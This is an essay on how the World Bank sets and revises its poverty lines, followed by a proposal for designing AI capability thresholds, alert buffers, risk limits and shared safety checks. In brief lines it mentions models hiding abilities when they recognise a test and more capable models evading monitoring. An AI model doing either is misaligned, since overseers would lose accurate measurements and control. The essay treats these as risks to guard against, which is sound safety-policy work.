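Countries set their own poverty lines, and richer countries set higher ones. Adding up national poverty counts would therefore apply a different standard in each country, as the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains. In 1990, a group of researchers converted the lines of some of the poorest countries into a common currency using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates adjusted so that a dollar buys about the same amount everywhere. In six of these countries the line was about $1 per person a day in 1985 prices, and that amount became the first international poverty line.

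The Bank's *World Development Report* for 1990 called the line "inevitably somewhat arbitrary", as quoted in Brookings' *Why the World Bank is taking a wide angle view of poverty*. According to Pritchett and Viarengo, the Bank meant it only as the lowest plausible global line. Pritchett was then a junior economist at the Bank, and he recalled in a VoxDev podcast that he had objected because millions of people above the line were still poor. But the line gradually became a goal in itself. The United Nations adopted it for its development goals, and in 2013 the Bank made ending extreme poverty one of its two goals.

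The World Bank now has three poverty lines, each the median national line for a group of countries. The table shows them with the latest world figures, from the Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) and, for the middle line, its *Measuring Poverty*.

| Line (2021 prices) | Countries whose median line it is | Previous line (2017 prices) | People below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | Low-income | $2.15 | 811 million, about 1 in 10 |
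| $4.20 | Lower-middle-income | $3.65 | Almost 1 in 5 |
| $8.30 | Upper-middle-income | $6.85 | 3.7 billion, nearly half |

The 811 million is a projection for 2026. For 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, the World Bank (2026) estimates 824 million.

To set the lowest line, the Bank takes one national line from each low-income country. For each country, it finds the level of consumption that reproduces the official poverty rate. It can't convert the official amount directly, because countries measure consumption differently and often have several lines for different regions. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of Ethiopia, where the official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so Ethiopia's line counts as $2.59. The Bank had 23 such lines, ranging from about $1.50 to $5. The middle one was Burkina Faso's,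 at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

### The revision of June 2025

The Bank followed the same rule in 2025 as before, but the prices, national lines and surveys behind it had all changed. Together, these changes raised its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 by 125 million, to 817 million.

Our World in Data separates the effect of the new data from the effect of the higher line. American prices rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, so a line with the same purchasing power as the old $2.15 would have been $2.38. With that line and the new data on incomes, about 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor, roughly 150 million fewer than in the old estimate. The Bank's estimates of the poorest people's incomes had risen, partly because India had a better survey and partly because living costs in poor countries were lower than earlier price data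 had suggested. Raising the line from $2.38 to $3.00 then added about 277 million people.

Most of that last increase came from new national lines. Several low-income countries, mainly in West Africa, had adopted surveys that capture more of what households consume. Recorded consumption rose, and the countries raised their poverty lines to match. The World Bank therefore regards the higher line as a better measurement of the cost of basic needs, not a more ambitious standard.

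This makes sense for countries with the new surveys, but it could overstate poverty in countries that still use less complete ones. Suppose a farmer consumes $3.20 a day, but the survey misses 40 cents' worth of meals eaten away from home. The farmer would appear to live on $2.80 and would count as poor under a line based on fuller surveys.

The effects differed by region. According to the World Bank (2025), the revision raised the 2022 poverty rate in Sub-Saharan Africa from 37.0% to 45.5% but lowered it in South Asia from 9.7% to 7.3%.

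A fixed rule leaves officials little room to choose a line that suits them, and this revision made the Bank's own goal harder to reach. The Bank wants extreme poverty below 3% by 2030, but projected in 2025 that the rate would be 9%. However, moving the line also makes progress towards a target harder to follow. A commission led by Anthony Atkinson had advised the Bank to leave the line alone until 2030, and the Bank has changed it twice since, as The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) points out. The Bank reduces the problem by recalculating its figures back to 1990 and keeping a separate series in the old prices.

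### India at three lines

India's older surveys asked people what they had consumed in the past 30 days. The newer method asks about the past 7 days for perishable goods, the past year for five kinds of infrequent purchase, and the past 30 days for everything else. According to Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*, people estimate a week's food spending more accurately than a month's and report more of it.

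The 2011–12 survey used both methods, so statisticians can compare them. India's Press Information Bureau, a government press office, reports that the new method lowered that year's measured poverty rate at the $2.15 line from 22.9% to 16.2%. About 85 million people were no longer counted as extremely poor, though their lives had not changed. The Bank made other improvements at the same time, such as adjusting for local living costs, so the change in questions may not explain the whole difference.

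With the newer method in both years, the results are as follows.

| Line | 2011–12 | 2022–23 | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | 16.2%, or 206 million people | 2.3%, or 34 million | 14 | 86% |
| $3.00 (2021 prices) | 27.1%, or 344 million people | 5.3%, or 75 million | 22 | 81% |

Poverty in India fell steeply at either of the two lower lines, but most Indians are still poor at the highest line, $8.30 a day. The World Bank estimates that 3.8 billion people worldwide lived on less than that in 2022, and that about 41% of them are in South Asia, which makes nearly 1.6 billion. Only about 500 million South Asians live outside India, so even if all of them were below the line, more than a billion Indians would be too, or over 70% of the country. About 2%, 5% or more than 70% of Indians were therefore poor in 2022–23,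 depending on the line.

Economists also disagree about the survey itself. The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* cites estimates of the 2022–23 poverty rate that range from 9.9% to 26.4%, and notes that the size of the decline since 2011–12 is also disputed. Publishing results at several lines would not settle this disagreement, because any error in the survey affects the results at every line.

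### Whether a low line flatters the trend

The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Sanjay Reddy have argued that a lower poverty line makes the reported trend look better. World Bank figures fit their argument. The number of people living on less than $3.00 a day fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, while the number living on less than $8.30 was about 3.7 billion in both years. The *share* of people below $8.30 did fall, from roughly 70% to nearly half, because the world's population grew by more than half.

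Other comparisons fit it less well. In India, poverty fell by a larger proportion under the lower line, but by fewer percentage points. When the Bank raised its line in 2025, its estimate of extreme poverty rose by 6 percentage points for 1990 but only 1.5 for 2022. The reported number of people who had escaped extreme poverty therefore rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion, although new price data also contributed.

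The poverty rate at the lowest line, $3.00, has not changed since 2019, while the rates at $4.20 and $8.30 have kept falling at their earlier pace, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the Bank's findings. Most people who have left extreme poverty since 2000 now live on between $3.00 and $8.30, so their further gains can show up only at a higher line. Those still below $3.00 live mostly in places with little economic growth.

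A low line therefore flatters the trend when many people are crossing it, and does the opposite when growth passes the poorest by.

### The case for an upper line

Pritchett and Viarengo would keep the low line but add an upper one of $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, ten times the old $2.15. A count of people below a poverty line ignores gains above it, so they look for a line high enough that ignoring those gains does little harm.

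One of their methods is to ask when an extra dollar stops mattering much. They assume that its value to a person declines steadily as consumption rises, at a rate drawn from earlier studies. Compared with a dollar for someone living on $2.15, a dollar for someone at a higher line $L$ is then worth

$$\left(\frac{2.15}{L}\right)^{1.5}$$

At the Bank's old top line of 6.85 dollars, this comes to 18%, which is too much to treat as zero. At 21.50 dollars it is 3%. The exponent is uncertain. A lower one of 1.1 gives 28% and 8% at these two lines, and a higher one of 1.9 gives 11% and 1%.

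Their other method is to choose a decent standard of living and find out how much people must consume to reach it, so the line depends on the standard chosen. One version uses household surveys from five countries and defines the standard by six conditions: electricity, safe water, private sanitation, children who finish primary school, no child who died before age five, and no malnourished young child. In Bangladesh, a household at $2.15 a person has an estimated 8% chance of meeting all six, and a household at $6.85 has a 51% chance.

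| Standard | Line it implies (2017 prices) |
|---|---|
| Food takes a third of the budget, as the US poverty line assumed in the 1960s | $20.10 |
| Food takes 22% of the budget, as it does for Europe's poorest fifth | $41.50 |
| A 90% chance of meeting all six conditions | $21.10 in Ethiopia to $29.20 in Bangladesh |
| The average poverty line of the ten countries with the highest consumption, set by a common formula | $30.50 |

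The estimates for the six conditions leave out Pakistan, where the predicted chance never reached 90%. For Nigeria, Pritchett and Viarengo had to extrapolate beyond the richest households in the survey.

These results are strong evidence that $6.85 is too low to mark the end of poverty, but much weaker evidence that $21.50 is the right line. Pritchett and Viarengo chose that figure partly because a round multiple is easy to remember, and they acknowledge that what counts as "near enough" to zero is a matter of judgement.

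An upper line also saturates, though in different countries. At $21.50, 99.4% of Pakistanis and 99.9% of Malawians are poor, so the line hardly distinguishes the two countries, even though their rates at $2.15 are 4.8% and 70%. The upper line is more useful for a country such as Türkiye, where 0.4% of people are poor at $2.15 and 59% at $21.50.

The choice of line can change conclusions about policy. Pritchett and Viarengo cite a World Bank study of how much the economic growth needed to reduce poverty would add to greenhouse gas emissions. Ending extreme poverty would add 4.9%, which suggests little conflict between development and climate goals, but bringing everyone up to $6.85 a day would add 45.9%.

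### The case for keeping the low line

Three World Bank economists replied in August 2026 with *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*. They equate living on $3.00 a day with a family of six spending $675 a month in 2026 prices. More than a hundred economies have extreme poverty rates below 1%, so we no longer learn much about them from the line. But dozens of countries still have rates of 40% or more, and at the typical historical pace they would need at least three generations to reach 3%.

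The three economists also argue that a low line directs attention to the people in greatest need. Raising it to $30 would, at the margin, shift attention to countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, which have the largest shares of people just below that level. This is a good objection to using a high line with a headcount, which changes only when someone crosses the line, but it is weaker when the high line is used with a measure that gives more weight to the very poor, as Pritchett and Viarengo recommend.

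But some of these measures give the poorest little priority. With a line at $30, the squared gap falls 28 times as much when a small gain goes to someone living on $2 as when it goes to someone on $29, which avoids the problem in the Slovakia example. Yet a gain for the person on $2 counts only 1.3 times as much as the same gain for someone on $8, because both are so far below the line. An agency using this measure would have little reason to help the person on $2 rather than the person on $8.

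It is less clear whether the low line has helped the worst off. It may have drawn attention to extreme poverty in reports and speeches without directing more aid to the poorest. *An End to Extreme Poverty?*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, argues that donors have largely ignored the line when distributing aid.

The poorest have gained little recently. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026, but by only 10% among people in extreme poverty. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people who rise above the poverty line leave the second group. Suppose three people live on $1.00, $2.00 and $2.90, and each gains 20 cents. The third is no longer extremely poor, so the average among the extremely poor falls from $1.97 to $1.70,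 even though all three people are better off.

One figure in the August reply avoids this problem because it covers a fixed share of the world's population, the poorest tenth. That group's income has grown by about 0.1% a year over the past decade. This supports keeping a measure of the very poor, although the headcount alone would not have revealed the stagnation.

Both sides accept that a dollar matters most to the poorest. Pritchett and Viarengo themselves calculate that it is worth more than five times as much to someone on $2.15 a day as to someone on $6.85. The two sides disagree about whether a gain for the person on $6.85 should count for less or for nothing.

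### The prosperity gap

In 2024 the Bank introduced a measure that counts everyone's gains but gives the most weight to the poorest. The prosperity gap is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a set standard. For $N$ people with incomes $y_i$ and a standard $z$, it is

$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z}{y_i}$$

The standard was originally $25 a day in 2017 prices and is now $28. Suppose three people live on $2.80, $5.60 and $28 a day. To reach the standard, the first person's income must be multiplied by 10 and the second's by 5. The third is already there, so the factor is 1. The average of the three factors is 16/3, or about 5.33. The table shows what happens to it if one person's income doubles.

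| Whose income doubles | Poor at $3.00 | Poor at $8.30 | Prosperity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5.33 |
| The poorest person's | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3.67 |
| The middle person's | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4.50 |
| The richest person's | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5.17 |

Each headcount changes in response to only one of the three gains. The prosperity gap falls with all three, and falls most when the poorest person gains. It also separates the very poor from the fairly poor much better than the squared gap with a high line does. A small gain for someone on $2 reduces the prosperity gap 16 times as much as the same gain for someone on $8.

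The measure has no line for people to cross, so it can't saturate the way a headcount does. The choice of standard also matters little, because raising it from $25 to $28 multiplies every country's result by the same amount and leaves rankings and percentage trends unchanged. By this measure, progress has slowed sharply. The gap narrowed by about 3% a year between 1990 and 2013, halving over that period, but has since narrowed by barely 1% a year.

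Its main weakness is sensitivity to tiny incomes. If a survey wrongly records one person in a thousand as living on 2.8 cents a day, that person has a factor of 1,000 and adds about 1 to the group's average. Statisticians can reduce this effect by replacing implausibly low incomes with a minimum value, but someone has to choose that minimum. Like the squared gap, the measure is also harder to explain than a headcount.

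### What the Bank changed

The World Bank's corporate goals now cover poverty at the upper-middle-income line as well as extreme poverty, according to its publication *A higher standard of poverty in a changing world*. The Bank's published indicators include the poverty rate at all three lines, the number of people below the $3.00 line, and the prosperity gap.

The Center for Global Development's *Evolving the World Bank's Twin Goals* calls the Bank's approach to higher lines a mistake and recommends keeping the low line, but with a fixed definition. The Bank did keep the low line, and the headline of its September 2026 update was still that one person in ten lives in extreme poverty. Unlike the electricity tiers, the other measures appear in the same regular updates as that figure because they use the same surveys.

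## Designing thresholds that keep informing

The World Bank kept its lowest poverty line and added other measures alongside it. AI developers could do the same with their capability thresholds, but only some of the lessons from poverty and electricity apply to AI.

### Where the comparison holds

Yes-or-no indicators hide progress in both fields. A household that goes from one lamp to a refrigerator counts as having electricity access both before and after, and OpenAI's models stayed at High while they became much better at hacking.

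Both fields also need a rule for revising their thresholds. The World Bank has a fixed method for its lowest line, but according to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting its framework in response to events. A developer that waits for such events may have to choose new thresholds when it has a valuable model to release.

### Where the comparison fails

Poverty and electricity statistics describe millions of people, so individual errors often cancel out. Suppose half of 10,000 households have electricity and a survey misclassifies 5% of each half. It wrongly counts 250 households as having electricity and 250 as lacking it, so the measured access rate is still 50%. An AI developer judges a few models, often one at a time, so a mistake about a dangerous model isn't offset by other errors.

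People use poverty rates mostly for information, and nothing has to stop when a rate changes, but when a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may have to delay an expensive product. The developer therefore has a reason to dispute the result, and its staff need to know exactly what each level requires of them.

Surveyors can also observe poverty directly, whereas nobody has observed the catastrophes that the frameworks aim to prevent. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If $n$ model-years pass without one, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above roughly $3/n$ per model. Ten models in use for three years each would rule out a chance above about 10%. Ruling out a chance above one in a million would take three million model-years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that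 even the baseline is getting harder to measure, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

Finally, a developer or its model can affect the test result. A developer tests its own product and may profit from the result, whereas the statisticians who run a household survey usually don't. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2) and that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target (1.20). They also agreed that accredited outsiders should check whether models exceed thresholds (1.28). A model that recognises a test may also hide an ability.

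The experience with poverty and electricity therefore supports describing models in more detail, but it can't show when a developer should stop. Seven changes to the design of thresholds could help with one or both tasks.

### More levels

A developer can divide the range below its main threshold into levels and add another level beyond what its most capable model can do. Outsiders can then see a model's progress before it reaches the main threshold, and the developer can strengthen safeguards gradually. Google's tracked capability levels are a small step in this direction.

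Each level needs its own tests, and models will reach the top scores on the lower-level tests first. More seriously, a scale of levels is based on the assumption that abilities arrive in a fixed order. A model might find flaws in software as well as an expert but lose track of a simple attack with ten steps. If the scale ranks carrying out such an attack below finding flaws, evaluators won't know where to place the model. Levels therefore work best for a single skill, or with a rule that the most worrying result decides the level.

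### Alert thresholds with a stated buffer

An alert threshold gives useful warning only if it is far enough below the capability threshold. This distance, the buffer, has to cover the progress that models make before the next assessment and while the developer prepares safeguards. It also has to cover any ability that the tests miss. If capability doubles every $d$ months, assessments are $T$ months apart, safeguards take $L$ months to prepare, and tests may underestimate a model by a factor of $e$, then the capability threshold $C$ and the alert threshold $A$ should satisfy

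$$\frac{C}{A}\ \ge\ e\times 2^{(T+L)/d}$$

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at 60 hours on METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If assessments are six months apart, safeguards take three months to prepare, and a model's true time horizon may be 1.5 times its measured one ($e = 1.5$), the ratio of the threshold to the alert level is about 8.5. The alert should then come at a measured time horizon of about seven hours. If the doubling time fell to three months, it should come at five hours.

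*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the European Union's code of practice requires a safety margin to cover improvements after an assessment, weaknesses in the assessment itself, and safeguards that fail. It also finds that companies often leave out such margins. With a large margin, staff must investigate many harmless models and may start to ignore the alerts.

Any developer that decides when to start work on safeguards is forecasting capabilities, even if it doesn't publish the forecast. Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough, which is the best argument against having one. But if a developer states the doubling time it assumes, others can compare that with actual progress and ask for a larger buffer when progress speeds up.

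### Continuous results with uncertainty ranges

A developer can publish a model's score with the range of values compatible with the data, instead of reporting only that the model is "below" the threshold. It can then require the *top* of the range to be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is success in 15% of attempts at a simulated attack, and a model succeeds in 10 attempts out of 100. The 95% range is about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the developer can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. If it succeeds in 40 attempts out of 400, the range narrows to about 7.4% to 13.3%, and the model passes. A rule based only on the 10% score would pass the model in both cases, whereas this one gives developers a reason to test more.

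Narrowing the uncertainty range around a result mostly takes more testing, and halving it takes about four times as many attempts. The range also covers only chance variation. If the test measures the wrong skill or the model performs below its ability, 400 attempts will produce a narrow range around a misleading number.

A continuous measure may soon play a part in limits for the whole industry. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its perplexity is

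$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, and it can show small improvements long after scores on a set of exam questions have levelled off near the maximum.

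However, perplexity doesn't measure any particular danger. A small fall in perplexity could come with a large gain in hacking ability or with none, and further training on long tasks can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also has a floor, because nobody can perfectly predict what people will write. The limits would depend only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). That is sensible, because perplexity is better for choosing which models to test more closely than for judging which are safe.

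### Thresholds stated as a probability and size of harm

Koessler and colleagues suggest, as an example of a risk threshold, that an AI system must not increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

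AI rules tend to specify only the size of the harm. California's Senate Bill 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. "Plausibly" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000.

Risk thresholds use the same units for different dangers, so a developer can check whether it is stricter about biology than about hacking. They can also limit the total risk from many models. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards. Regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, a government that accepted a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from the whole industry could allow each of 20 equally risky models one in 20,000. With 40 models, the limit for each would be one in 40,000.

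Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, a government accepts a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, and 50 criminal groups attempt one each year. Each group's chance of success must stay below about 0.02%. Experts estimate that this chance would be 0.01% with help from a model that scores 40 on a hacking test, 0.02% with one that scores 55, and 0.1% with one that scores 70. The capability threshold should therefore be 55. If the number of groups doubled, the threshold should drop to 40, even though the models hadn't changed.

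Estimating the probabilities is the difficult part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines expert estimates in a simulation, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. It expresses the risk from each kind of cyberattack as expected economic damage per year. These figures are easy to compare, but a 1% chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $1 billion produce the same figure. Regulators more often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, at least where lives are at stake.

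*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. They can include defences as well as attacks, and evaluators can update them as new evidence arrives. But each yes-or-no cause added to an event doubles the number of probabilities to estimate, so an event with three causes needs eight and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond.

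Both methods have to account for factors that vary together. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat the factors as independent. For example, two steps of an attack might each have a 10% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 1% if the steps are independent, but 10% if both depend entirely on the same skill.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may cover a very broad range. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the estimate runs from one in 100 to one in a million, the developer still can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit.

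Developers have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, which may be the best objection to relying on risk thresholds directly. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the results. But someone still has to choose the limit, and officials disagree widely about what it should be. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

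*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers a short-term compromise in which developers describe the harm as a scenario in words and attach a numerical probability to it. This would be more informative than "severe harm" with no probability. Until estimates improve, a risk threshold is more useful for checking where a developer has set its capability thresholds than for replacing them.

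### Regular reports on residual risk

A report published at fixed intervals, like Anthropic's Risk Reports, can cover all of a developer's models whether or not any has crossed a threshold. This helps reveal what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", the build-up of small risks from many models.

Writing such reports takes skilled staff away from other safety work. More seriously, a developer can describe the risk as "low" every time without having to do anything as a result. Since catastrophes are too rare to test such a judgement, a report should also include forecasts of more common events. Suppose a developer forecasts a 5% chance, for each six-month period, that outside testers will find a general way around its refusals, and they find one in three of the next four periods. Its estimates of residual risk would then deserve much less trust.

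### Rules for retiring tests and revising thresholds

A developer could decide in advance when to stop using a test. For example, it might retire a rule-out test once two successive models score above 90%, and run the replacement alongside it for one more model. It could also set a fixed date to review each threshold and, after a change, report results at both the old and new thresholds for a time. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for updating thresholds frequently (1.47) and for checking models against them at regular intervals (1.41).

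The main drawback is the work of building replacements, which keeps getting harder. Fixed rules can also be too slow, since a threshold reviewed once a year could be wrong for eleven months. But if developers can change their thresholds at any time, they can loosen them whenever a model gets close to crossing them. A rule could let developers tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review, after an outside body has examined the reasons.

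### Separate readings for capability, safeguards and exposure

Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses a model and what they attack. Separate readings of exposure, safeguards and capability are useful because each affects the expected number of successful attacks per year. That number is the malicious attempts to use a model each year (exposure), multiplied by the share that get past its safeguards and by the chance that the model's help leads to a successful attack (capability).

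| Invented case | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Succeed with help | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| More capable model, better safeguards | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| Older model, wider release | 100,000 | 1% | 2% | 20 |

A capability rating would rank the second model as the most dangerous, although it leads to the fewest attacks. But the number of attacks alone wouldn't show how much that result depends on the model's safeguards. If those safeguards became as weak as the older model's, the second model would lead to ten attacks instead of one.

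The Multi-Tier Framework's rule of taking the lowest rating would not work here, because strong safeguards are supposed to compensate for high capability. The readings also aren't fully independent. A more capable model may be better at evading monitoring, so a developer has to test the safeguards again for each model. Exposure is especially hard to measure, since attackers hide and a developer can't count the users of a model whose weights are public. With separate readings, someone still has to decide whether an improvement in one makes up for a decline in another.

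The seven options differ in what they add and in how soon developers could use them.

| Option | Main benefit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| More levels | Shows progress below the threshold | Ready where good tests exist |
| Alert thresholds with a stated buffer | Leaves time to prepare | Ready, with rough forecasts |
| Continuous results with ranges | Separates a clear pass from a doubtful one | Ready |
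| Risk thresholds | Connect the limit to harm | Useful as a guide, too uncertain to decide alone |
| Residual-risk reports | Cover all models together | Ready |
| Retirement and revision rules | Keep saturated tests from reassuring people | Ready, if developers can build replacements |
| Separate readings | Keep one score from hiding another | Partly ready; exposure is hard to measure |

### An invented example with three models

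A developer releases three models in one year. Its only threshold for cyber risk is the ability to break into several well-defended systems without human guidance. It tests the models in January, June and November, and all three are below the threshold.

Another developer uses the same threshold as the top of a five-level scale. For each level, the developer specifies the evidence needed to place a model there, the safeguard required and how long the finding remains valid. Findings expire sooner for more capable models, because a small further gain in capability would matter more.

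| Level | Evidence | Safeguard | Finding expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails most beginners' hacking exercises, even with good tools | Routine checks for misuse | 12 months |
| 2 | Solves exercises with known flaws but can't carry out a complete attack | Refusals, which the developer tests before release | 9 months |
| 3 | Completes attacks on a simulated office network in at least one attempt in ten | Classifiers, and live monitoring during tests | 6 months |
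| 4 | Finds unknown flaws in widely used software and builds working attacks | Outsiders test the safeguards; only vetted users get full access | 3 months |
| 5 | Breaks into several well-defended systems without guidance | No release or further training until an outside body accepts a safety case | 1 month |

If this developer had the same three models, its results would be as follows.

| Model | Tested | Single threshold | Five-level scale | Finding expires |
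|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January | Below | Level 2 | October |
| Second | June | Below | Level 3 | December |
| Third | November | Below | Level 4 | February |

The single threshold gives the same result three times. The scale shows that the models have risen one level every five months and that only one level remains. The next model might reach it by April, although the levels aren't equal steps and progress could slow. The developer therefore has reason to prepare a safety case now.

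The expiry dates prompt retesting, which a list of levels alone would not. The first model's finding expires in October, while customers are still using the model. When the developer retests it with newer tools, it completes attacks on the simulated network and moves to Level 3. The newer tools let people do more with the same model. With only the single threshold, it would still have passed, and its safeguards would have stayed the same.

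The scale can also mislead. Suppose a fourth model is poor at hacking software but excellent at writing personal messages that trick employees into giving away their passwords. It fails the Level 3 tests, so it gets Level 2. A reader would conclude that cyber risk had fallen from Level 4 to Level 2, and the developer would use weaker safeguards, although criminals could get into more companies than before. The single threshold would also miss this danger, but it wouldn't show an improvement. The developer needs a separate scale for deceiving people, but could add one only after noticing the danger.

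### Disputes, stopping rules and false precision

More levels mean more boundaries to argue about. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a test can be wrong by five points either way, one threshold leaves 10% of models in doubt, while the four boundaries between five levels leave 40% in doubt. But these disputes usually matter less, because neighbouring levels require similar safeguards. With a single threshold, one doubtful result can decide whether a model is released normally or not at all. Giving a model the higher of the two levels until a dispute is settled would also discourage its developer from prolonging the dispute.

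The second objection is that a graded scale weakens a clear stopping rule. If every level leads only to more safeguards, a developer could add a little monitoring at each one and never have to stop. Schuett and colleagues' survey suggests that a scale can avoid this by including both further examination and a pause. When a model exceeds a risk threshold, experts preferred further examination (1.49) to a strict rule, but they clearly supported a pause when a model crosses a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27).

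Levels can also make uncertain judgements look exact. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores may hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. For example, an average of Level 5 for biology and Level 1 for hacking would be meaningless. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the evidence and the range, such as "Level 3 or 4". A result of "below" also sounds equally certain whether a model failed every test or narrowly missed the threshold.

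### A few binding triggers with graded reporting around them

A developer can keep two or three triggers that require specific action and publish graded results for everything else. Similarly, many industries already set an upper limit on risk and require companies to keep reducing risk below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable. The limit applies however companies interpret the duty to reduce risk further, which critics call vague.

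Some triggers can require steps short of stopping work. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to carry out deeper tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision. In the five-level example, reaching Level 4 could bring in outside testers and reaching Level 5 could halt training. A trigger for a halt should also apply when the developer *cannot rule out* that a model has reached the level, since proof may come too late.

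The graded part is likely to be weaker than the yes-or-no part. Tiered electricity surveys remained occasional because they were expensive, and OpenAI did not act on early warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Developers should therefore have to respond in writing whenever a reading changes by a level, even if only to say that no new safeguard is needed. This would take little effort and would later show whether anyone had noticed the warning.

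Binding triggers would work better if several companies shared them, since companies are reluctant to stop alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

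OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it. It also wants the limits to change as confidence in safety improves and human abilities grow. If developers judged when confidence had improved, they could raise each limit as their models approached it. Someone else should therefore decide when to loosen a shared limit.
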